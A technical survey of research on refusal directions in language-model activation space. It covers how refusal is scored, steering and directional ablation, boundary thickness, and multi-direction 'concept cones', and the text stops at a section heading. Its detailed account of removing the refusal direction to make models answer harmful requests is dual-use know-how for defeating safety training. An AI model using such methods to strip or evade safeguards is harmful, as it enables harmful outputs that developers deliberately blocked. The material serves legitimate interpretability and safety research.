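# How Sharp and How Thin Refusal Boundaries Are in Language Model Activation Space

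## What a refusal boundary is and how it can be measured

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to follow users' instructions but decline some of them. A model that will list the benefits of yoga will usually decline to explain how to break into a building, and this kind of reply is called a refusal. Some requests fall between those a model reliably answers and those it reliably refuses. For these, the outcome is uncertain, and a small change in wording can alter it.

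Researchers also look for this dividing line inside the model. For each piece of text it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The refusal boundary is the set of points at which the model is as likely to refuse as to comply. Its shape matters for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) and for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

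### From a request to a point

A chat model receives a request inside a fixed template, which marks where the user's turn ends and where the model's reply begins. Software splits the whole text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector they read. Writing h for the vector of one token at the start of a layer:

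h̃ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h′ = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Here h′ is what the next layer receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from this description. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

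Experiments on refusal usually intervene here because of the additive design. Information that one layer writes along a direction stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a change at one depth can affect everything downstream. The individual coordinates have no special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step at the start of each layer.) This is why researchers studying refusal describe directions and rarely mention individual coordinates.

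After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply from the vector of the template's last token.

### Scoring a refusal

Locating a refusal boundary requires knowing which side of it each reply falls on. The cheapest method is to search replies for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of thirty phrases on about 215,000 replies, where having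 a model read each one would be expensive. Such lists catch standard refusals well, but they miss unusual ones and wrongly count as refusals replies that contain a refusal phrase and then comply.

A reply without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, a user asks for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, and the model explains that it is round. They therefore add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two scores also disagree in the opposite case, when a reply opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful material.

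Experiments that change activations are also hard to score, because a large enough change makes a model produce nonsense. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows nonsensical replies that phrase matching counts as successful jailbreaks and that Llama Guard often flags as unsafe. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, whose instructions exclude irrelevant output, handled them better. Some scoring rules cover such replies explicitly. For example, the judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) is instructed to mark garbled text as a non-refusal unless it clearly refuses. A graph on which refusal vanishes under heavy steering may therefore show a model that has become incoherent, and only a separate coherence check can rule that out.

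Many experimenters now use a second language model, the judge, to score replies. Early checks were encouraging. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of items, against 95% agreement among the experts themselves. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to direct requests and to several kinds of attack, and found accuracy close to chance. One judge's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on one model. The sample was hard to score because it included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, of which human raters found 1,437 harmful. The judges could still be accurate on ordinary refusals. The result does cast doubt on published attack success rates, the share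 of harmful requests that end in harmful compliance under an attack, because those rates count flagged replies.

Replies that neither refuse nor help are the hardest to grade. *SpeechJBB* (2026) sorts replies into refused, deflected and jailbroken, and compares its judge with two human annotators. They disagreed in 54 of 360 comparisons, and in 52 of those one side had chosen "deflected". In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 replies from one model to eight graders. The share they labeled non-refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share they labeled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest compliant shares came from small graders that tended to label compliant answers as evasive, especially when the answers were framed as fiction or history. A drop in the refusal rate is therefore a different measurement from a rise in harmful compliance. When a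 grader must choose between two labels, the apparent boundary depends on how it classifies evasive replies.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) points out that a judge prone to over-refusal may decline to judge, so it uses a phrase list followed by human review instead.

For geometry, the most convenient score avoids reading replies altogether. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens. Call that set R. Adding up the probabilities of those tokens at the last position of the template gives an estimate of the refusal probability, and its log-odds make a continuous scale:

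P(refuse) ≈ sum of p(t) over the tokens t in R

refusal score = ln [ P(refuse) / (1 − P(refuse)) ]

A score of zero means even odds, so zero marks the refusal boundary on this measure. The method needs only one pass through the model per request and detects shifts too small to change the reply. But it is crude. For Google's Gemma 2B, the set of refusal tokens contains only "I", which can also begin a helpful sentence, and the score misses refusals that come later in the reply. Arditi and colleagues also use the score to filter their data, discarding harmful requests that score below zero and harmless ones that score above it. This makes the contrast between the two groups clearer, but it removes the requests that fall on the unexpected side of the boundary, so the filtered data cannot show how common they are.

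### Finding a direction and moving along it

The usual recipe for a refusal direction is a subtraction called difference in means. One runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and averages each set:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The result has a direction, along which the two averages differ, and a length, the distance between them. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind and computed r at every layer and at each template token after the request, which gave them dozens or hundreds of candidates per model. Using another 32 requests of each kind, they chose the candidate whose removal most lowered the refusal score on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to raise the average refusal score on harmless requests above zero.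 Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since a direction near the output may represent only the word "I". For Llama 3 8B, they chose a candidate from layer 12 of 32.

Two operations use the result. Activation steering adds the vector, scaled by a strength α:

h → h + αr

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r. With r̂ for the same direction scaled to length one:

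h → h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, so the size of the shift depends on where that component started. If two activations have components of 5 and 2 along r̂, steering by −3 moves them to 2 and −1, still 3 apart, while ablation moves both to 0. Whether 0 lies on the compliant side depends on the model. Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and token, and steering at a single layer. They found that one direction was enough to switch refusal off and on in each of thirteen chat models.

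### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of refusal as "brittle" or "shallow" tend to run together several things that an experiment can measure separately.

- **Margin** is the distance from a given request's activation to the refusal boundary. Every request has its own.
- **Sharpness** is how steeply the refusal probability changes at the boundary.
- **Thickness** is the distance over which that probability moves between two fixed levels, such as 90% and 10%.
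- **The number of directions that matter** is how many independent ways of moving an activation have to be controlled before refusal reliably switches on and off.

Sharpness and thickness are related, but they can differ because refusal curves vary in shape. A real curve can be steep at the midpoint and still have a long tail, with refusal still at 15% well past the boundary. Such a tail increases the 90–10% width without changing the slope at the midpoint. If every curve had the same S-shape, either measure would determine the other, and a sharper boundary would always be thinner.

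The number of refusal directions depends on whether one counts by geometry or by effect, and neither count measures how thick the boundary is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and finds that they point in measurably different ways. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so they count as roughly one by effect.

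### Boundary thickness before language models

The idea of measuring a boundary's thickness comes from image recognition, where researchers worried about adversarial examples. These are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. The established measure of safety was the margin. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) proposed thickness as a better measure in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*.

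Their definition works with pairs of points. Take x₁, to which the classifier gives label i, and x₂, to which it gives label j. Let g(x) be the probability of label i minus the probability of label j, so that g is zero at the boundary between the two. Walk in a straight line from one point to the other, and measure the length of the stretch on which g lies between two chosen levels a and b. Thickness is the average of that length over many pairs:

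Θ = E [ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{a < g(x(t)) < b} dt ], where x(t) = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₂

The symbol 1{…} equals one where the condition holds and zero elsewhere, so the integral gives the fraction of the line inside the zone.

For a linear classifier with two classes the average has an exact value. Suppose the probability of the first class is σ(w·x + b₀), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function, w is the vector of weights and b₀ is a constant. Then g equals 2σ(w·x + b₀) − 1. Write g̃(u) for 2σ(u) − 1. Measured at right angles to the boundary, on a line long enough to cross both levels, the thickness is

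Θ = (g̃⁻¹(b) − g̃⁻¹(a)) / ‖w‖

Larger weights make the boundary thinner. For the levels 90% and 10%, g is 0.8 and −0.8, and the formula gives a thickness of 2 ln 9 / ‖w‖. The textbook margin is a special case of thickness. It is the worst case over a dataset when a = 0, b = 1, and x₂ is the boundary point nearest x₁.

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They drew a line from each image to an adversarial version of it, evaluated the network at 128 points along the line, and averaged the results over 320 lines. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, had thicker boundaries than ordinarily trained networks. Networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had thinner ones. The networks with thicker boundaries were also more accurate on blurred,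 noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Among a further set of networks trained on adversarial examples, thickness distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but the average margin did not. The smallest margin did not help either, because some images always lie very close to the boundary, which made it almost zero for every network.

They also built a training method on the idea, called noisy mixup, which blends some pictures with pure noise, using an eleventh label for "none". It raised accuracy from 2.0% to 11.7% under a strong attack and from 78.5% to 83.6% on corrupted pictures, but lowered it from 96.0% to 94.4% on clean ones.

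An image classifier errs as soon as a picture crosses the boundary. With the margin held fixed, the picture crosses at the same distance whether the boundary is thick or thin, so it isn't obvious why thickness should help, despite the correlation. Part of Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a thin boundary can tilt to pass through a narrow gap between the classes, along a direction that hardly matters for the picture but that an attacker can exploit. They proved that, for linear classifiers, thickness limits how far a boundary can tilt this way.

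*RDI* (2025) objects that measures like this one require generating adversarial examples first. In statistical theory, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that a classifier's excess risk under attack is comparable to its ordinary excess risk plus a term for the susceptibility of its boundary, and that reducing that term can lower accuracy. It leaves open whether the term helps explain why neural networks are so sensitive in particular directions.

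### What must be chosen to measure activations this way

In a chat model, the point x is an activation, and the classifier is the part of the network after it, with "refuse" and "comply" as its labels. A researcher then has to make several choices that are already fixed when x is an image.

The effect of a push depends on the layer where it is applied. A push at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B passes through twenty more layers, which can amplify or damp it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found evidence of damping. They moved activations around circles and measured how far apart neighbouring points were a few layers later. The layers drew neighbouring points together in basins around natural activations and spread them apart at a ridge between two natural activations. Along the refusal direction in the chat version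 of Llama 3 8B, many tokens had a pair of these basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from compliant replies. This is what one would expect if small pushes do little and a push past the ridge does a lot. But the refusal experiment is an illustration on a handful of replies, and it measures how much the layers stretch activations, not the probability of refusing.

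The measured distance to the boundary also depends on which tokens are steered. Arditi and colleagues steered every token of the request and the reply. Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?", at a higher strength, and the model refused. Both steered along the refusal direction, but a strength of 5 at one token is far less steering than a strength of 5 at several hundred, so the distances they give for the boundary cannot be compared.

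The width of a refusal boundary is hard to interpret without a unit of length, and no single unit is the right one. Activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, so a push of 6 units may be large at one layer and small at another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides the refusal direction by the average length of the activations at the same layer, which allows comparison across layers and models. Finlayson and colleagues keep the length fixed and report angles. Another natural unit is the length of r, so that a strength of 1 covers the distance between the harmless and the harmful average. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* takes its margins from a separate classifier whose scale differs between models, so it compares them only within a model. In all three of its models, harmful requests that the intervention failed to correct had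 smaller margins on average than those it corrected, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay closer to the boundary than those it answered.

The measured thickness also depends on the direction of the line. Every thickness was much larger when Yang and colleagues measured between random pairs of pictures, because a line that crosses a layer at a slant travels farther through it. At 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the measured thickness is twice the true one. A difference in means may not meet the refusal boundary at a right angle, so a thickness measured along it may overstate the true one.

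Outsiders who cannot read a model's activations can measure only its behaviour. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) makes many small changes to a prompt sent to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and computes the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if every variant has the same outcome. Most prompts scored zero. Fewer than 6% of all variants led to compliance, but about a third of the prompts that the models refused were unstable under at least some changes. Mixed outcomes suggest that a prompt lies near the boundary, but they do not measure its distance from the boundary in activation space, and either a thick boundary or a small margin would produce them.

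### A worked example

A simple model shows how these quantities come apart. Let s be a request's position along the refusal direction, with larger values meaning more refusal, and suppose that

P(refuse) = σ(k(s − s₀))

The boundary lies at s₀, where the slope is k/4 per unit, so a larger k makes the boundary sharper. The 10–90% width is 2 ln 9 / k, the same formula as for the linear classifier but with k in place of ‖w‖. The width is about 2.2 units for k = 2 and 8.8 units for k = 0.5.

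Now put a harmful request 6 units inside the refusing side of each boundary and push it toward compliance.

| Push toward compliance (units) | Refusal probability, k = 2 | Refusal probability, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.1 | 10% | 37% |
| 10.4 | under 0.1% | 10% |

The sharp and gradual boundaries both need a push of 6 units to bring refusal down to 50%, so a sharp boundary is not necessarily a close one. Beyond that point, refusal falls faster at the sharp boundary, reaching 10% at 7.1 units compared with 10.4 for the gradual one. Below it, the sharp boundary refuses more reliably. With no push at all, the gradual model answers the harmful request about once in 21 attempts, so a user who keeps asking will get through, while the sharp model answers about six times in a million. The sharp boundary is therefore safer against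 an attacker who can only repeat the request, but less safe against one who can push beyond 6 units.

In this model, the log-odds score equals k(s − s₀), which is sharpness times margin, so neither can be inferred from the score alone. For example, a request 6 units inside a boundary with k = 2 and a request 24 units inside a boundary with k = 0.5 both score 12. To tell them apart, one has to move the activation and measure how fast the score changes.

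Averages over many requests can mislead in a similar way. Measured curves, such as the one in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), usually plot the share of requests refused against steering strength. If a hundred requests each switched instantly from refusal to compliance, with margins spread evenly between 2 and 10 units, the share refused would fall from 90% to 10% over 6.4 units. The boundary would look thick even though each switch was sharp. Distinguishing a gradual switch from a spread of margins requires curves for individual requests.

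## A single direction that controls refusal in thirteen chat models

Most later work on the geometry of refusal either builds on the experiment by Arditi and colleagues or disputes it. They began by looking for a refusal circuit, meaning the neurons and attention heads that produce refusals. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed their paper, describes how they found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it. They turned instead to features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to some property of the text. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that its presence puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

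### Models, prompts and the choice of direction

The thirteen models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34), Gemma (2 and 7), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70) and Llama 3 (8 and 70). In safety training, Qwen and Yi learned from example replies, while Gemma and the Llama models also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. Because the result appeared in all thirteen models, a quirk of one company's training could not explain it.

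Arditi and colleagues took the harmful requests from four public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. They removed any overlap with their test requests. A typical Alpaca request asks for a list of vegetables or a short description of a beach, so the difference between the averages may reflect topic and style as well as harm. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a result by Petrov, who found no working refusal direction after matching the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic. This suggests that the usual direction carries some information about topic.

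For Llama 3 8B, the selection procedure considered 160 candidate directions and chose one from the first of the five template tokens after the request. It ranked candidates by their effect on refusal, so the chosen direction may not be the one that best separates the two groups.

In the April post, the team also plotted activations along their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless requests, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The team called this strong evidence that refusal occupies a single dimension. The interventions are better evidence, because a plot shows where requests lie but not whether their position affects the model's response.

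### Removing the direction

The necessity test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies across the thirteen models. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

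At least 14 replies therefore contained no refusal phrase but still counted as safe, so the rise in harmful compliance is closer to 82 points than 94.

An ablation that damaged the model generally could also stop it from refusing. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues ran the ablated models on four standard tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods). These are the changes in percentage points for the largest model in each family:

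| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns show small changes in both directions, so general damage cannot explain the loss of refusal. TruthfulQA scores fell slightly in all five models, which suggests that ablation removes a little more than refusal.

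Some ablated models still refused many harmful requests when they had a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. On 159 HarmBench requests, the three ablated Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when they ran with their default system prompt, and with 61% to 80% without it. The system prompt made much less difference for three Qwen models, which complied with 75% to 84% in either case. Llama 2's system prompt includes explicit instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is short and has none. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the ablated models had lost their trained refusals but could still follow instructions, including an instruction not to help. If they are right, the direction is necessary for trained refusals, but a model can decline without it when its prompt gives it a reason to.

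### Adding the direction

The sufficiency test added the direction at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca requests. The models began to refuse requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In the April version of the test, it refused to name five books on machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. The added direction produced a justification as well as a refusal, so it affected more than the opening words of the reply.

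The earlier version of this test, in the April post, is a more independent check of the hypothesis than the paper's version. In the paper, the procedure could select a direction only if it induced refusal on a validation set, so it was likely to do the same on new harmless requests. For the April post, the team had selected directions only for their ability to remove refusal, but the same directions also induced it.

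The team did not regard this half of the experiment as new. Earlier researchers had added a harmfulness direction to another chat model, Vicuna 13B, and raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. A supervisor of the project later said that people often wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering vectors.

### What the two tests establish about the boundary

An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates. If we rotate the space so that the refusal direction is one of the axes, ablation sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. Holding this one coordinate at zero throughout the network was enough to move almost every refused request across the refusal boundary. This result would be surprising if refusal depended on many unrelated signals, each able to trigger it alone.

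At the chosen layer and token, adding the full difference in means moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. A push of that length would cross the boundary whether it lay a tenth or nine tenths of the way along, so crossing it does not mean that the boundary is close. Ablation is no better a measure of distance, because it shifts each request by a different amount and repeats the shift at every layer.

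The tests also don't measure sharpness, because they compare only two conditions, with and without the intervention. Suppose the logistic curve of the earlier worked example holds, and an intervention moves a request from 12 units on one side of the boundary to 12 units on the other. Refusal then falls from above 99.7% to below 0.3% whether k = 2 or k = 0.5, so a test on 100 requests could not distinguish the sharp boundary from the gradual one. Arditi and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which hides gradual changes because the model always outputs its most probable next token. If the first token of a refusal has a 40% chance and the first token of a helpful reply has a 60% chance, the model always starts the helpful reply.

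More than one direction could pass both tests, since neither necessity nor sufficiency implies that a direction is unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports eleven distinct directions that are similarly effective.

In their April post, Arditi and colleagues said they did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a written refusal. They thought a better method than difference in means might yield a cleaner direction. They called the direction they found the refusal direction for convenience and made no claim about its meaning, which could be "harm", "danger" or something with no human interpretation. They were unsure whether the finding would hold for future models, which would be larger and might be trained differently.

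### Choosing a direction without reading replies

The original selection method relies on the opening words of refusals, so it has no usable signal when a model refuses in unusual words or refuses everything. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a method that uses only activations.

COSMIC starts from the same kind of candidates. It then finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests look least alike, and compares average activations there. A good direction, when added to harmless requests, should make their activations resemble those of ordinary harmful requests. Removing it from harmful requests should make them resemble harmless ones. COSMIC measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

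score = cos(harmless + direction, harmful) + cos(harmful − direction, harmless)

Each term is an average activation, and the minus sign means ablation. COSMIC keeps the original method's limits on late layers and on side effects for harmless requests.

In all seven models where both methods found a direction, the two directions came from the same layer or adjacent layers, and in four of them also from the same token. The original directions were therefore unlikely to be artefacts of scoring refusals by words such as "I".

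In a harder test, a system prompt made each model refuse everything while COSMIC chose among candidate directions. Siu and colleagues then removed the prompt and tested the chosen directions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless requests. They compared ordinary ablation, which sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, with a variant by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), which works at one layer and sets the component to its average on harmless requests.

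| Model | Harmful compliance, component set to zero | Harmful compliance, component reset to harmless average | Harmless requests refused after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 78% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% | 3% |

The compliance figures were within two points of those for directions chosen under normal conditions, so COSMIC did not need examples of the model complying to find a direction that makes it comply. The results also depended heavily on the intervention. Gemma 2 27B appeared immune to one method but complied about half the time under the other. The original selection procedure found no acceptable direction for this model. For both Gemma models, zero seems to be a poor choice of value for a harmless activation.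 After the addition, the larger Llama and Qwen models refused fewer harmless requests than the smaller ones, although ablation worked about as well or better on the larger models.

Adding a refusal direction at a higher strength did not always produce more refusal. Siu and colleagues added one at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 to five models that rarely refused, three of them ablated versions of standard models and two that hobbyists had trained to comply. A strength of 1 cut harmful compliance by 10 to 20 points, but at strengths of 2 and 3, the ablated Gemma 2 9B complied more often than with no steering. They conclude that either refusal is not linear in these models or the difference in means misses its real structure.

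### How well the result holds on newer models

The ablation result has held up well on ordinary chat models. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3 8B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to get models without safety behaviour for a psychological study. Ablation raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 2–8% to 77–100%.

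The refusal direction also carries over between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extracted refusal directions from Chinese, German and Thai prompts in three models. Ablating any of them raised compliance with harmful requests to close to or above 90% in the other languages in which the models normally refuse. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from about 58% to above 90%.

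Adding the direction gives less uniform results. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had complied with around 90%, it still complied with 41% and 43%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions raised refusals of acceptable requests greatly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma.

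Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer ones did not consistently retain more refusal after refusal directions were removed. Compared with its older counterpart, the newer model retained anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more.

Reasoning models are the most serious test, because they write out a chain of thought before replying and the decision to refuse can come at any point in it. The single-direction result extends to some of them. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B had a 91% attack success rate on JailbreakBench after the direction was ablated, and complied with only 1% of harmless Alpaca requests after it was added. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, got weaker results from four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Ablation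 raised harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since their measure also depends on how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, and gives unfinished replies a zero.

The chain of thought also affects whether a model complies. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed with each other much more than replies that shared only a prompt. For one prompt to a distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs), two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

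*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separated the two influences in a model of the same kind, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful instructions the model had refused. Steering against refusal reversed 39% of the refusals when the original chain of thought was kept fixed, 70% when there was no chain of thought, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. A single direction could therefore undo nearly all the refusals in this model, but much of its effect came through the reasoning the model wrote while steered.

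## How many directions refusal occupies

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal off and on in thirteen chat models. Later studies found many other directions with the same effect, including whole cones of them, and kinds of refusal that even five directions do not reliably control. These findings seem contradictory partly because researchers have counted different things, and the counts need not be equal: the directions that are enough to control refusal, the directions that carry information about it, and the directions one would have to remove to stop the model from refusing.

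### Searching for refusal directions

Difference in means yields one direction per layer and token, so it cannot show how many others would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it with gradient descent, while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

They required two properties of a refusal direction. Adding it at increasing strength must steadily raise the probability of refusal, which they call monotonic scaling. Ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones, which they call surgical ablation. The search minimises a sum of three penalties:

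loss = L_ablate + 0.2 L_add + L_retain

L_ablate is small when the ablated model answers harmful requests, L_add is small when the steered model refuses harmless ones, and L_retain is small when ablation leaves the replies to harmless requests unchanged.

The team ran the search on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Under ablation, the searched directions were about as effective as the difference in means, with attack success rates on JailbreakBench differing by less than 3 points in every model. When the team subtracted a direction instead of ablating it, the searched directions did better by 4 points on average. They also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by about 40%.

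The search looks for directions that reproduce example replies, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated those examples, both refusals and harmful answers, by steering with the difference in means. Every direction it finds therefore reproduces effects of the original one, and the team acknowledges that this bias may hide other mechanisms. The search also depends on how replies begin. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) repeats it on the Qwen3 models with thinking mode turned off, because otherwise the first token of each reply would not match the examples.

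### Concept cones

To look for more than one direction at a time, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a set of N vectors b₁, …, b_N, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. They required every combination of these vectors with non-negative weights to work as a refusal direction. Such a set of combinations is a concept cone:

cone = { λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero }

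The weights cannot be negative because moving along −b₁ would weaken refusal. The team tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but five is only an approximate limit, because more of the sampled directions had low attack success rates as the dimension rose. Larger models supported more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B version). In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it. In the Qwen2.5 models, most directions could make the model refuse harmless requests, even in cones where many failed to stop it from refusing harmful ones.

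Different directions within a cone succeed on somewhat different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the team sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. With few samples, this succeeded more often than randomly sampling the same number of replies under one fixed direction. With many samples, the advantage disappeared.

A simple mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose only two coordinates of an activation matter, a and b, and the model refuses when a + b exceeds 5. A harmless request sits at (0, 0) and a harmful one at (4, 4). Ablating a moves the harmful request to (0, 4), where the sum is 4 and the model complies. Ablating b, or any direction between the two axes, also makes the model comply. Adding 6 units along any of these directions makes the model refuse the harmless request. Every direction in the two-dimensional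 cone between the axes therefore passes both the ablation test and the addition test, even though the refusal boundary is one straight line and the decision depends only on a + b.

### Directions that leave each other alone

Two refusal directions can affect each other even when they are at right angles. Removing one leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged at the point of intervention, but later layers process the altered activation, and the change can spread. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and then ablated each in turn. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

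They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass if, at every layer, ablating μ leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and λ unchanged, and ablating λ does the same for μ:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

When the search penalized violations of independence, it found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Ablating any one of them led to much higher attack success than ablating a random vector, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each direction added to the ablation, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain.

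A search could find directions that change behaviour when someone intervenes on them but that ordinary text never affects. To check, the team used an automated attack that appends text to a request, and optimised that text to suppress the first independent direction. The direction's presence in the activations fell considerably, and the attack succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Input text can therefore affect at least one of the new directions.

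The team concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence also fits a weaker claim, that several independent signals feed one decision. In the example above, ablating a has no effect on b, and removing more of the sum pushes more requests below the threshold. Representational independence tests whether two signals affect each other, not whether separate parts of the network act on them.

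### Eleven kinds of refusal

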